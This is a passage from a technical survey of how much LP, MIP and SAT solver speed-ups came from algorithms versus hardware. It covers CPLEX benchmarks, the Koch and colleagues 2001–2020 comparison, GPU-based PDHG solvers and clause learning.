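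Whether algorithms or hardware contributed more depends on whether Bixby's or Lodi's figure for the algorithmic speed-up is used. Machines became about 1,600 times faster at LP in the 16 years from 1988 to 2004. If they gained as much at MIP from 1991 to 2007, algorithms account for 58% of the combined speed-up on a log scale with Bixby's figure and 36% with Lodi's. Bixby says in his slides that current software on a machine from 1991 would be about 300 times faster than software from 1991 on a current machine. For 2007, under the same assumption about hardware, new software on the old machine would be 18 times faster than old software on the new machine by Bixby's chained factor, but 24 times slower by Lodi's.

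Koch, Achterberg and colleagues (2010), in *MIPLIB 2010*, put the algorithmic speed-up from CPLEX 1.2 to 12.2 at a factor of 55,000. Including hardware gains, they estimated that MIP solving had become something like 100 million times faster in 20 years. This implies that hardware contributed a factor of about 1,800 and that algorithms account for 59% of the speed-up on a log scale. The 55,000 figure presumably also comes from chaining, because it is so far above Lodi's result.

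Their paper also counts how many problems could be solved, a measure that doesn't depend on any average. In 2003, a public library of 60 difficult MIPs contained 22 that a good solver could finish within an hour on a PC of the time, and 35 that nobody had solved. By the end of 2010, 41 were solvable within an hour and four remained unsolved. Hardware, algorithms and specialised programs written for particular models all contributed to this.

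### Hard models and single features

Later direct comparisons show how much the speed-up depends on the difficulty of the models. Koch and colleagues (2022) cite a test in which Bixby's group ran 758 models on CPLEX 5.0 (1997) and CPLEX 8.0 (2002). The geometric mean speed-up was about 12 overall, but 528 on models that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. The average of 12 includes the 1998 jump, which alone was a factor of more than 10 in the chained record.

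Tobias Achterberg and Roland Wunderling, two CPLEX developers, continued the comparison from version 8.0 to version 12.5, from 2012. The geometric mean speed-up over 2,928 models was 4.71, or a doubling every four and a half years. It was as high as 78.6 on the models hardest for version 8.0. The older version reached the 10,000-second limit on 732 models and the newer one on 87, so Koch and colleagues think these figures understate the speed-up.

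Grouping models by the old version's running time biases the comparison in the other direction. Running times depend partly on luck, so some models end up in the hard group because the old version had an unlucky run. The new version would look faster on these even without any improvement. This bias is unlikely to explain a factor of 78.6, but it makes the gap between easy and hard models look wider than it is.

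Achterberg and Wunderling also switched off parts of CPLEX one at a time. According to *PaPILO* (2022), a paper on presolve software, models that needed at least 10 seconds took 11 times as long on average without presolve. In a similar test of Gurobi in 2019, the factor was 9. Bixby and Rothberg had earlier measured about 10, and in their tests only cuts mattered more.

These slowdowns show how much a finished solver relies on a feature, not how much of the historical speed-up the feature caused. Presolve, for example, was already in use around 1980. The features also interact. As Koch and colleagues explain, one presolve step can remove variables and so allow another to remove more, but when a developer switches off one feature, the others often do part of its work. The open-source solver SCIP slows by only 6% without the PaPILO presolve library, probably because SCIP's other presolve routines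 find many of the same simplifications.

If either of two families of cuts could remove the same 90% of a search tree, switching off one would leave the tree unchanged, while switching off both would make it ten times larger. Tests that switch off one feature at a time would therefore show no benefit from either family. If instead each family worked only in combination with the other, switching off either one would make the tree ten times larger. Multiplying the two results would give a factor of a hundred, although the two families together reduce the tree by only a factor of ten.

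## Linear and mixed-integer programming, 2001 to 2020

Most of the studies so far followed one product, CPLEX. Koch and colleagues compared the leading commercial solvers of about 2001 with those of 2020, and measured how much faster the machines had become. The old solvers were CPLEX 7.0 (2000), Xpress 14.10 (2002) and, for LPs only, MOSEK 3.2 (2003). The new ones were CPLEX 12.10 (2019), Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11 (both 2020) and, for LPs only, MOSEK 8.1 (2017) and COPT 1.4 (2020). They compared the "virtual best" solver of each group, meaning whichever solver in the group was fastest on each model.

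The old machine was an 870 MHz Pentium III PC, and the new one had an eight-core Intel i7-9700 processor. Twenty years turned out to be close to the limit for such a test, as the old programs failed to run on one of the team's newer systems. The new solvers do not run on the Pentium III, so the team could test only three of the four combinations of old and new solvers and machines. Any gain that needs both new code and new hardware therefore counts as algorithmic.

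### How much faster the machine became

In the first of two hardware tests, CPLEX 7's barrier code solved 33 LPs without crossover on both machines. The i7 was 21 times faster on average, and 16 to 47 times faster on individual LPs.

The second test used network simplex, a form of the simplex method for sending goods through a network at the lowest cost. CPLEX 7.0 and 12.10 take exactly the same number of steps on all 16 test problems, so this part of the program probably did not change in between. Koch and colleagues list these average times in their slides:

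| Program | Machine | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 7.0 | Pentium III | 1,146 s |
| CPLEX 7.0 | i7, otherwise idle | 55.6 s |
| CPLEX 12.10 | i7, otherwise idle | 55.8 s |
| CPLEX 12.10 | i7, fully loaded | 121 s |

Network simplex depends heavily on memory speed. It ran 20.6 times faster on an otherwise idle i7 than on the Pentium III, but only 9.5 times faster when another program kept the memory busy from all the i7's cores.

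The i7's clock runs only four to five times as fast as the Pentium III's. Most of the remaining factor of four or five presumably comes from faster memory and from processors that do more in each clock cycle.

A hardware factor of 20 is right for running one job at a time on one core. Running eight separate jobs at once slows each job but completes more work in total. If each job slowed to half speed, the i7 would still do about 80 times as much work as the Pentium III in the same time.

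Neither test included a MIP. Koch and colleagues also use the factor of 20 for MIPs, an assumption that is plausible because MIP solvers spend much of their time solving LPs.

### Nine times for LP, fifty times for MIP

For the algorithmic factor, all solvers ran on the i7. The 60 LPs came mainly from the benchmarks of Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University who has published solver comparisons since the late 1990s. The 339 MIPs came from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, the public library of test models. The old and new solvers both finished 56 of the LPs and 105 of the MIPs within 24 hours, and the averages cover only those:

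| | LP | MIP |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware factor | about 20 | about 20 |
| Algorithmic factor | about 9 | about 50 |
| Product | about 180 | about 1,000 |
| Algorithms' log share | 42% | 57% |
| Doubling time of the algorithmic factor | 6.3 years | 3.5 years |

Hardware therefore contributed more than algorithms in LP, and less in MIP. LP algorithms improved much more slowly than in Bixby's period, when their speed doubled every 16 months. Koch and colleagues write that LP theory advanced little after 2001. The algorithmic gains came from better presolve, code that better exploits sparsity, and parallel barrier methods.

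The averages hide a wide spread. For a few MIPs, the team compared the old solvers on the Pentium III with the new ones on the i7, so these speed-ups include hardware:

| Model | Nodes, old | Nodes, new | Time, old | Time, new | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mas76 | 467,454 | 192,719 | 198 s | 3.50 s | 57 |
| air05 | 1,961 | 2,189 | 440 s | 2.11 s | 209 |
| qiu | 36,452 | 4,434 | 1,393 s | 1.49 s | 935 |
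| cap6000 | 16,768 | 1 | 268 s | 0.10 s | 2,680 |
| neos1171737 | 28,354 | 1 | 116,745 s | 2.67 s | 43,725 |

The last model took 32 hours in the old set-up and under three seconds in the new one, because the new solver needed no branching. On air05 the search tree grew slightly, but the new set-up was still 209 times faster. Dividing by a factor of 20 for hardware leaves a factor of about 10 for faster work at each node and extra threads.

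On mas76, the slowest new solver took 45 seconds on one thread, only 4.4 times faster than the old solver on the Pentium III. The hardware alone should have made it about 20 times faster, so this new solver would probably have been slower than the old one on the same machine. A comparison of virtual bests leaves out such cases.

Later writers have sometimes misquoted the averages. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites Koch and colleagues, along with a 2025 survey, for MIP speed-ups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s. The average in Koch and colleagues is three orders of magnitude, including hardware, and even the speed-up on neos1171737 is less than five.

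### What eight threads do to the split

The old MIP solvers ran on one thread. Koch and colleagues ran the new ones once with one thread and once with up to eight, and kept the faster time. The algorithmic factor of 50 therefore includes any gain from the extra cores, although a PC in 2001 had only one core. Developers had to redesign their code to use the extra cores, so this gain is not purely due to hardware.

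Koch and colleagues do not report a speed-up factor for a single thread. In the extreme case, where eight threads made every MIP eight times faster, the algorithmic factor would fall from 50 to about 6, and the algorithms' log share from 57% to 27%. The real gain must be much smaller, because solvers rarely use eight cores that efficiently. But if the extra threads made solvers more than 1.6 times faster on average, and we count that gain as hardware, then hardware contributed more than algorithms in MIP too. Multithreading probably inflates the algorithmic factor less in LP, because the old barrier codes of Xpress and MOSEK could already use several threads.

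A lucky result was also more likely for the new solvers, because their MIP result could be the best of six runs (three solvers, each with two thread settings), while there were only two old solvers.

That luck has become less important over time, at least for single-threaded solvers. Koch and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each model ten times and measured how much the number of nodes varied. The average variability score was 0.138 for the old solvers, 0.070 for the new ones on one thread and 0.114 for the new ones on eight. Users benefit from more consistent performance, but speed-up factors don't measure it.

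The team could not accurately measure times below one second, so it counted them as one second. This understates the speed-up on models that the new solvers finished in less than a second, some of which had taken the old solvers up to 6,000 seconds.

### The models that only the new solvers could solve

The factor of 50 describes fewer than a third of the MIPs. Of the 240 models in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, 149 were out of reach of every old solver for a full day, even on the i7. The new solvers needed 104 seconds for them on geometric average. They finished 123 of the 149 within ten minutes and all but two within an hour. (The paper once gives the number as 156, but 149 matches its figure of 62%.)

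Dividing one day by 104 seconds gives a speed-up of 830, which Koch and colleagues call misleading. It is a valid lower bound for these 149 models, because every old run would have taken more than a day. But it is a poor estimate of the speed-up on MIPs in general, because the 149 are by definition models that the new solvers could solve and the old ones could not.

Combining both groups of models in one average makes the result depend on how the experimenter scores a failure. Koch and colleagues calculated the speed-up on the MIPLIB 2017 set for two time limits and three scoring rules:

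| Time limit | Failure counts as the limit | Failure counts as 10 × the limit | Failure counts as 100 × the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The solvers are the same in all six cases. If the old solvers fail on 70% of the models and the new ones on none, raising the penalty tenfold multiplies the geometric mean by 10^0.7, or about 5, roughly the step between neighbouring columns. With a hardware factor of 20, the algorithms' log share would be 55% at the top left of the table and 75% at the bottom right. Koch and colleagues prefer to report two results, a factor of 50 on the models that both old and new solvers solved and the 62% of models that only the new ones solved.

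The 62% also depends on how models were chosen for the library. A model qualified for the 2017 benchmark set only if at least one solver of the time could finish it within four hours and at least half of the solvers needed ten seconds or more. The difficulty of the models was therefore matched to solvers of about 2017, not to those of 2001. A set chosen by the same rule in 2001 would have contained only models that the old solvers could solve, and many of them would have been trivial for the new ones.

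Koch and colleagues also left out 12 models that the new solvers could not finish within six hours, because the old ones would hardly have done better. That is reasonable for measuring speed, but it excludes models that solvers still could not finish in that time after twenty years of progress. Five models from the 2003 edition were still unsolved when they wrote.

### Why a faster machine solves few new MIPs

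Extending the time limit from two hours to 24 let the old solvers solve only 14 more models. A machine 12 times faster would have had the same effect for a user who stops after two hours. Better algorithms made it possible to solve at least 149 more models on the same machine.

If each additional yes-or-no decision in a model doubles the search tree, a machine 20 times faster can handle only about four more decisions in the same time. An algorithm can help much more if it makes the tree grow more slowly. Suppose a model assigns ten different routes to ten identical lorries. The lorries in any one plan can be numbered in about 3.6 million ways, and a solver that does not detect this may search through many of them. Symmetry detection, one of the improvements of this period, lets the solver search just one numbering.

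Some other new methods find good plans earlier. The RINS heuristic, for example, takes the best whole-number plan so far and the current LP answer, fixes every variable that has the same value in both, and solves the much smaller MIP that remains. Other methods avoid repeated failures, such as conflict analysis, the MIP counterpart of clause learning in SAT.

According to Koch and colleagues, a MIP typically goes from unsolvable to solved first, almost always because of a better algorithm. Hardware and algorithms then both make it faster to solve until it counts as easy, and after that most further gains come from hardware. Averages over models that both old and new solvers can finish therefore leave out the first stage, in which algorithms matter most.

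Supercomputers occasionally solve a hard model. According to Koch and colleagues' slides, they solved two from the 2003 edition, ds and stp3d. On another, t1717, a run on 103,680 cores found better plans but did not prove that any of them was the best.

LP is different, because an old code can solve almost any LP that a new one can, given enough time and memory. Memory was the main obstacle for zib03, an LP with 29 million variables and 20 million constraints. When it appeared in 2008, barrier methods needed about 256 gigabytes to solve it. Christian Bliek solved it in 2009 by keeping part of the data on disk, which took 139 days, at 56 hours per step. About ten years later, new codes on an 88-core machine with two terabytes of memory solved it in 16.5 hours. Here bigger machines made new problems practical, though developers also had to move their codes to 64-bit addressing to use the memory.

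### More cores and smaller trees

Better algorithms leave fewer nodes to divide among extra cores, and on some models only one. Of the 339 MIPs, the old solvers solved two without branching, while the new ones solved 25.

The new solvers needed more than half an hour for 13 of the 149 newly solvable models, and on four of these a single thread was faster than eight. On such models, the solver spends most of its time on one hard LP at the start. The eight-thread version can try several LP methods in parallel, but they compete for memory, and some cores may have to wait for others. A single thread can also run at a higher clock speed, up to 4.7 GHz instead of 3.6 GHz.

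While clock speeds were rising, every solver became faster, regardless of the shape of its search tree. Graphics processors did not contribute to these results, because none of the leading solvers used them in 2020.

### Settings, tuning and the choice of models

All solvers ran with their default settings. Koch and colleagues concede that the defaults have probably improved, so an expert could have gained more by tuning the old solvers than the new ones. But the new solvers have more settings to tune. If experts in 2001 routinely tuned their solvers, the factor of 50 overstates the speed-up they saw, but it is a fair figure for people who use the defaults.

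They also warn that the LP test set probably favours the new solvers because it contains models that had given existing solvers trouble. Tuning to public test models may also make the new solvers look better. Mittelmann (2025), in *Latest Progress in Optimization Software*, looked for signs of such tuning by keeping 16 of his 65 LPs secret. The Chinese solver OptVerse took 1.45 times as long as COPT on the 49 public LPs and 1.76 times as long on the full set. For the open-source solver HiGHS, the two ratios were 17.0 and 17.1. OptVerse may have been tuned to the public models, or the secret ones may just suit it less well.

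### MIP solvers since 2020

Independent evidence on commercial solvers has become scarce. At a conference in 2018, Gurobi's representatives claimed that their solver was 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress, using 99 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 models. They apologised at the same conference, according to *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019, slides updated in March 2026). The owners of CPLEX and Xpress then made Mittelmann remove their results from his benchmarks. Gurobi withdrew from them in August 2024 and Alibaba's MindOpt that December, according to his *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*.

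Before that, Mittelmann ran the same 240 MIPs on the same type of machine in two successive years, with a limit of two hours. Mittelmann (2022), in *State-of-the Art in Numerical Optimization Software*, gives only relative times, but the open-source solver CBC can serve as a yardstick because its results apparently did not change:

| Solver | Solved, 2022 | Solved, 2023 | Speed-up in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
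| Gurobi | 224 | 227 | 1.12 |
| COPT | 195 | 212 | 1.71 |
| HiGHS | 150 | 159 | 1.16 |
| SCIP | 137 | 137 | 1.00 |

COPT's jump looks like a young product catching up, since it launched only in 2019. Gurobi's 12% is below the 22% a year that Koch and colleagues found for the best solvers from 2001 to 2020. But Gurobi had only 16 models left to solve in 2022, so this benchmark could no longer show much increase in the number of models it could solve.

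Gains of this size are also hard to tell from chance. In 2025 Mittelmann reshuffled the rows and columns of the same 240 models and reran some of the solvers. COPT's average time fell from 133 to 103 seconds, while OptVerse's rose from 117 to 139, making COPT the faster of the two.

Results for single models vary far more. In *When Solvers Get Moody*, Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026) ran the open-source solver SCIP 100 times on each of about 1,000 MIPLIB models, changing only the random seed and the order of rows and columns. One model had never been solved before. SCIP failed to solve it within four hours in 98 runs, but solved it in almost three hours in one run and in 123 seconds in another. Someone who ran an old and a new version of a solver once each could easily have mistaken such a lucky run for a breakthrough.

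The later benchmarks do not show a large speed-up. Mittelmann's rerun after the October 2025 conference used a different machine and the reshuffled models, so its times cannot be compared with those of 2023. COPT solved 219 models, HiGHS 162 and SCIP 136, close to the earlier counts. COPT was 9.9 times as fast as SCIP, up from 7.1 times in 2023. If SCIP's speed did not change, COPT became about 1.4 times as fast in two years, although the newer machine's extra cores may explain some of the gain.

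*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison by SCIP's own developers, who ran versions 9.0 and 10.0 on identical machines, with three random seeds for each of 349 MIPs. Version 10.0 was 2% faster overall and 8% faster on models that took at least one version 100 seconds or more. It solved 888 of the 1,046 usable runs, compared with 886 for version 9.0. Part of the developers' work between the two versions went into reliability, and the bug fixes slowed the solver down. The developers had chosen models that earlier releases could solve, so the test could not identify newly solvable models.

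Lerede, Antonini and colleagues (2026), in *Open Energy Benchmark*, found a similar pattern on 213 energy planning models, including both LPs and MIPs. SCIP's performance had been stable for several years, while HiGHS had improved at about the same relative pace as Gurobi. JuMP's *An Open Energy Modeling update* (2025) reports that HiGHS performs very differently on energy models than on MIPLIB, so results from MIPLIB do not always carry over.

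Gurobi advertises a 92-fold speed-up on MIPs since version 1.1. That figure counts a failed run as taking ten times the 10,000-second limit and covers only models in the bracket above 100 seconds. On the MIPLIB 2017 set with a one-hour limit, a tenfold penalty for failed runs alone raised the speed-up measured by Koch and colleagues from 37-fold to 226-fold, so Gurobi's figure is not comparable with their 50-fold speed-up. Gurobi's figure also does not separate out the years since 2020.

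Some recent progress has been in finding good plans quickly rather than proving that they are the best. The usual measure, the primal integral, adds up over time the gap between the best plan found so far and the best known plan, so it is lower when a solver finds good plans early. *Race, Exchange, Improve* (2026) describes ReXi, a solver that lowered its average on this measure by 35% compared with the version its developers had submitted to a public benchmark. Over the same period, its average solving time fell by only 11%, and the number of models on which it proved the best answer rose from 116 to 124 out of 233. A planner who needs a good schedule within a minute would notice the improvement in the primal integral much more than the gains in solving time and proofs.

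## Linear programming on graphics processors since 2021

The leading solvers of 2020 did not use graphics processors (GPUs), but *H-PDLP* reports that by 2026, COPT, Gurobi, HiGHS, Xpress and NVIDIA's cuOpt all offered a GPU method for LPs. The method differs from both simplex and barrier, and it is slow on an ordinary processor (CPU), so it is hard to say whether the speed-up comes from the algorithm or the chip.

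### Why simplex and barrier stayed on CPUs

A CPU has a few powerful cores that work independently, while a GPU has thousands of simple ones that work in groups. All the cores in a group must carry out the same instruction at the same time on different numbers. NVIDIA's H100, the GPU in most of the tests below, has 7,296 cores for double-precision arithmetic.

Simplex can make little use of a GPU's many cores, because each step depends on the one before and involves a very sparse system of equations. Barrier methods have more work that can run in parallel, but their Cholesky factorisations need a lot of memory. Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, measured this memory use on 383 LPs, made by dropping the whole-number requirement from MIPLIB models. On average, an LP took up 4.9 megabytes and its factorisation another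 481. Multiplying the LP's matrix by a vector needed less than one extra megabyte, and a GPU did this more than 100 times as fast as a CPU on some of the larger matrices. The GPU speed-up for Cholesky factorisation was much smaller and depended on the model.

### Plans and prices

The new solvers use the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which comes from image processing. To see how it works, suppose the workshop could buy extra hours and plywood, or sell what it did not use, at prices of h per hour and w per sheet. With x tables and y benches it would earn

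50x + 40y + h(24 − 6x − 4y) + w(6 − x − 2y)

The workshop chooses the plan that makes this as large as possible, and an imaginary opponent chooses the prices that make it as small as possible. When the plan is 3 tables and 1.5 benches and the prices are €7.50 per hour and €5 per sheet, neither can do better by changing their choice alone, and the workshop earns €210. This pair of choices is a saddle point, and every LP with a best plan has one.

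PDHG looks for the saddle point with two alternating updates. For an LP with earnings c, limits b and a matrix A of coefficients, a plan z and prices p change as follows:

new z = max(0, z + η(c − Aᵀp))

new p = max(0, p + σ(A(2 × new z − z) − b))

The first update increases production of whatever is profitable at the current prices. The second raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything left over. It calculates shortages and surpluses as if the first update had changed the production plan by twice as much. Lu and Yang show on a small example that without this overshoot, the plan and prices can spiral away from the saddle point.

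Suppose both step sizes, η and σ, are 0.1, and the plan and prices both start at zero. A table then makes a profit of €50 and a bench €40, so the plan becomes 5 tables and 4 benches. Twice as many would need 92 hours and 26 sheets, 68 hours and 20 sheets too many, so the prices rise to €6.80 an hour and €2 a sheet. A table now makes a profit of only €7.20, and the next plan grows slightly, to 5.72 tables and 4.88 benches.

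The only computationally intensive steps are multiplying the matrix by the plan and the matrix's transpose by the prices, with no systems of equations to solve. Each entry of the two products is a separate sum, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once.

The drawback is that the method needs many steps. Once the plan and prices in this example are near the saddle point, they circle it about once every 59 steps and get only 0.6% closer with each step. Each further correct digit therefore takes about 400 steps, whereas simplex solved the whole problem in two.

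### What PDLP added

In 2021 David Applegate and colleagues turned PDHG into a general LP solver called PDLP. One of their main additions was restarting. PDHG's points circle the answer, so their average lies close to it. In the workshop example, the average over one full circle is roughly 20 times closer to the answer than the circle's starting point, while continuing for 59 steps without restarting would leave about 70% of the error. PDLP tracks such averages and restarts from one when the error has fallen far enough.

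PDLP also rescales the rows and columns of the matrix so that its entries are closer in size. It tries longer steps than the theory guarantees are safe, and it adjusts the balance between the plan's steps and the prices' steps. Lu and Yang report that, within 100,000 steps, plain PDHG solved 113 of the 383 LPs to a relative accuracy of 10⁻⁴ and the improved version solved 371. At 10⁻⁸, plain PDHG solved 48 and the improved version solved 334. A faster chip could not have changed these counts, because the limit was on the number of steps, not on time.

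Lu and Yang (2023) wrote the first GPU version of PDLP, *cuPDLP.jl*, which runs the whole calculation on the GPU to avoid slow data transfers. PDLP used a largely sequential calculation to decide when to restart, so they also had to replace this with an error measure that suits a GPU. A later version replaced averaging with Halpern iteration, which pulls each step slightly back towards the last restart point. On the same GPU, this version cut the average time from 12.0 to 8.6 seconds.

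### Accuracy and corners

A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ can allow a large violation of a single constraint, because PDHG solvers usually compare the combined violation of all constraints with the combined size of all limits. In a model with a million constraints, each with a limit of 100, a solution could exceed one limit by 10 and still pass. Simplex codes typically allow a violation of only 10⁻⁶ on any constraint, however large the model.

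With Gurobi's default settings, the largest violation is typically about 10⁻¹⁰ for simplex, 10⁻⁸ for barrier and 10⁻⁴ for PDHG (Rothberg, 2026, *Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms*).

Low accuracy can lead to a wrong answer. *H-PDLP* tests its GPU solver on 334 LPs that have no optimal solution, because their constraints contradict each other or the objective can improve without limit. With presolve and a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the solver reported an optimal solution for 29 of them. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, it classified all 334 correctly in an average of 2.1 seconds. Gurobi's dual simplex, running on 16 CPU cores, classified 332 in an average of 3.0 seconds.

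PDHG also does not normally finish at a corner. A MIP solver needs one so that dual simplex can quickly re-solve the LP after each split. Crossover can find a corner, but it is almost entirely sequential and often struggles when its starting point is inaccurate. Rothberg found that crossover time grew faster with model size than PDHG's own time in all four model families where he could measure both. In a fifth family, made up of gas network models, crossover never found a corner.

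Some uses of PDHG do not need crossover. *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (2026) describes tests in which Gurobi uses PDHG without crossover to search for good whole-number solutions.

### Times against commercial solvers

Lu and Yang compared their GPU solvers on an H100 with Gurobi's barrier method, without crossover, on 16 threads of an Intel Xeon. These are the shifted geometric mean times for the 383 LPs:

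| Presolve | Tolerance | cuPDLP.jl, GPU | Halpern version, GPU | Gurobi barrier, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10⁻⁴ | 12.0 s | 8.6 s | 14.9 s |
| No | 10⁻⁸ | 32.4 s | 24.8 s | 16.5 s |
| Yes | 10⁻⁴ | 7.4 s | 5.0 s | 4.7 s |
| Yes | 10⁻⁸ | 22.1 s | 18.1 s | 5.0 s |

The GPU solvers were generally faster only at low accuracy and without presolve, which most users would leave on. Lu and Yang point out that commercial presolve is designed mainly for simplex and barrier, so a version designed for PDHG might narrow the gap. With presolve on, the Halpern version was still faster than barrier on the 20 largest models at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, taking 17 seconds to barrier's 31.

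A faster version written in C did not change the overall result. *cuPDLP-C* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 18.5 seconds at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ on an H100 GPU, while COPT needed 3.1 seconds on a desktop CPU. Results varied widely between models. COPT solved cont11 in 0.19 seconds, while the GPU solver took 386 seconds even at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴. On savsched1, COPT took 5.6 seconds and the GPU solver took 0.1. The GPU solver also solved five LPs from quadratic assignment problems in 64 to 437 seconds each, while COPT could not solve any of them within an hour.

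Companies' own tests tend to favour what they sell. According to Lu and Yang's overview, NVIDIA reported that its GPU solver was faster than a leading CPU solver on 60% of the models that both solved, and 5,000 times faster on one. Gurobi reported that CPU methods still performed better on most of its internal models.

Rothberg, who works for Gurobi, used newer machines and much larger models, which he generated with the help of a language model. He compared PDHG on a recent NVIDIA GPU with barrier on a 64-core CPU, using the three largest models that both could solve in each of six families. Without crossover, PDHG was faster on two families, barrier was faster on one, and the other three were nearly tied. With crossover, barrier was faster on two families and PDHG on one.

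PDHG may become faster relative to barrier as models grow. In Rothberg's family of production-planning models, making a model ten times larger would multiply the time for PDHG steps by about 11 and the time for barrier steps by about 47. But he is unsure how realistic his generated data are, and PDHG's time did not grow the slowest in every family.

### zib03 in fifteen minutes

The most striking single case is zib03, the huge LP that a barrier code first solved in 2009:

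| Date | Method and machine | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Barrier, eight threads, part of the data on disk | 139 days |
| About 2021 | Barrier, 88 cores | 16.5 hours |
| 2024 | PDHG, one H100 | 916 seconds |

The total speed-up is about 13,000-fold, or a doubling every 13 months. The last step contributed a factor of 65. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, less than a third of what the barrier method needed, but that was enough for PDHG because the LP's 104 million nonzero entries take up about 1.3 gigabytes.

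The answers are not equivalent, however. Lu, Yang and colleagues left presolve out of their times, stopped at a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and did not look for a corner, which Koch and colleagues first found for this model in 2021. The method, the chip and the required accuracy all changed between the last two rows, so nobody can tell how much of the factor of 65 came from each.

### How a two-by-two test would score it

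The tests in *cuPDLP.jl* fill three of the four cells. For the 20 largest LPs, at 10⁻⁴ and without presolve, the average times were:

| | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier (Gurobi) | 416 s | not tested |
| PDHG (PDLP and cuPDLP.jl) | 736 s | 111 s |

Moving from barrier on a CPU to PDHG on a GPU makes the solver 3.7 times as fast. Switching to PDHG while staying on the CPU slows the solver to 0.56 times its original speed. Moving PDHG from the CPU to the GPU then makes it 6.6 times as fast.

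If the barrier method gained nothing from the GPU, as solver companies had largely found before 2023, the hardware factor would be 1, the algorithmic factor 0.56, and the remaining factor of 6.6 would come from combining the two. On a log scale, hardware would contribute 0%, the algorithm −43% and the combination 143%.

As in the invented example, leaving out one of the four times changes how the speed-up is divided between hardware and algorithm. Based on the three measured times, the GPU would seem to have contributed 143% of the speed-up, and the new algorithm, PDHG, to have reduced it. If barrier's assumed GPU time is used instead of PDHG's CPU time, the algorithm gets 100% of the credit and the GPU none. Neither division describes what happened, because PDHG was a poor choice on the CPU and barrier gained little from the GPU.

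The gain of 6.6 also mixes hardware and software effects, since PDLP and cuPDLP.jl differ in programming language and restart rule. PDLP also used the CPU badly, taking longer with 16 threads than with four. cuPDLP.jl was about 4 times as fast as an earlier CPU version in the same language on small LPs, 10 times as fast on medium ones and 18 times as fast on large ones. The GPU could do about 100 times as much arithmetic per second as the CPU but move data only 15 times as fast, so memory speed probably limited the gain on large models.

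In Rothberg's tests, the speed-up from hardware also depended on the method. Compared with an 8-core CPU, his GPU ran PDHG steps about 40 times as fast, and his 64-core CPU ran barrier steps about 8 times as fast. PDHG was so slow on the 8-core machines that he allowed it 50,000 seconds per model, instead of the 10,000 he allowed the other methods.

These are also comparisons between two chips on sale at the same time, so they do not measure how much hardware improved over the years. Lu and Yang concede that the H100 costs far more than their CPU and that a better CPU might have done better.

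The assumption that barrier gains nothing from a GPU has since become doubtful. In 2024 NVIDIA released a library for solving sparse systems of equations on its GPUs. *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (2025) compares the times of Gurobi and MadIPM, a barrier solver that can use these GPUs. On one large LP, opm2-z11-s8, MadIPM took 11 seconds and Gurobi 396, but on satellites3-40 MadIPM took 17 seconds and Gurobi 19. Some of the difference may come from the software rather than the hardware. Chen, Sun and colleagues write in *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) that GPU barrier solvers still depend on factorisations and so have trouble with very large models. If barrier ran three times as fast on the GPU in the table above, the joint factor would fall from 6.6 to 2.2.

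## SAT solving: old and new solvers on old and new machines

SAT solvers are easier to move between old and new machines than LP and MIP solvers are. Modern SAT solvers still read the text format that Johnson and Trick proposed in 1993, and Fichte and colleagues got old and new solvers to run on both a 1999 PC and a 2019 server.

### From backtracking to clause learning

A SAT solver receives its formula as a list of clauses. Each clause is a choice of literals, such as "c" or "not c", and the solver has to make at least one literal in every clause true. Here is a formula with four variables:

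1. not a, or not c, or d
2. not a, or not c, or not d
3. not a, or c, or d
4. not a, or c, or not d
5. a, or b

Davis, Logemann and Loveland published the basic method, backtracking search with unit propagation, in 1962. The solver guesses the value of one variable and then looks for clauses in which every literal but one is false. The remaining literal must be true, and that forced value may force others. If all the literals of some clause are false, the solver backtracks and changes its latest guess.

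Suppose the solver guesses that a is true, then b, then c. Clause 1 forces d to be true, and clause 2 fails. The solver changes c to false, so clause 3 forces d to be true and clause 4 fails. It then changes b to false and reaches the same two dead ends, although b did not cause them. After four dead ends, it changes a to false. Clause 5 now forces b to be true, and every clause holds.

A solver with clause learning finds the cause of the first dead end. Clause 2 failed because a, c and d were true, and d was true only because a and c were. The solver adds a new clause, "not a, or not c", and jumps back past b to its guess about a. The new clause forces c to be false, clause 3 forces d to be true, and clause 4 fails. This time the cause is a alone, so the solver learns that a must be false. It has reached two dead ends instead of the four reached by plain backtracking. If it had guessed ten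 irrelevant variables between a and c, plain backtracking would have reached 2,048 dead ends, while clause learning would still have reached two.

Clause learning does not help with every kind of formula. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) note in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that clause learning can need exponentially long proofs for parity constraints, which require an odd or an even number of variables to be true. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear equations, solves these constraints in polynomial time.

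Grasp introduced clause learning in 1996, and later solvers made it much faster. Chaff (2001) added watched literals. A clause with 50 literals cannot force a variable's value while two of them are not yet false, so the solver watches only those two and ignores the clause until one becomes false. This saves a lot of time because solvers spend most of a run on unit propagation, the process of finding and setting forced values. When Chaff had to guess, it also favored variables involved in recent conflicts.

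When a solver restarts, it drops all its current guesses but keeps the learned clauses, so a bad early guess does less damage. RSat, which won the 2007 competition, restarted often and gave each variable the value it had last held, so each restart lost little work.

Learned clauses also pile up and slow down propagation, so solvers have to delete some of them. Glucose, which won in 2011 and 2012, gives priority to keeping clauses that connect few separate guesses, because these tend to force values again soon.

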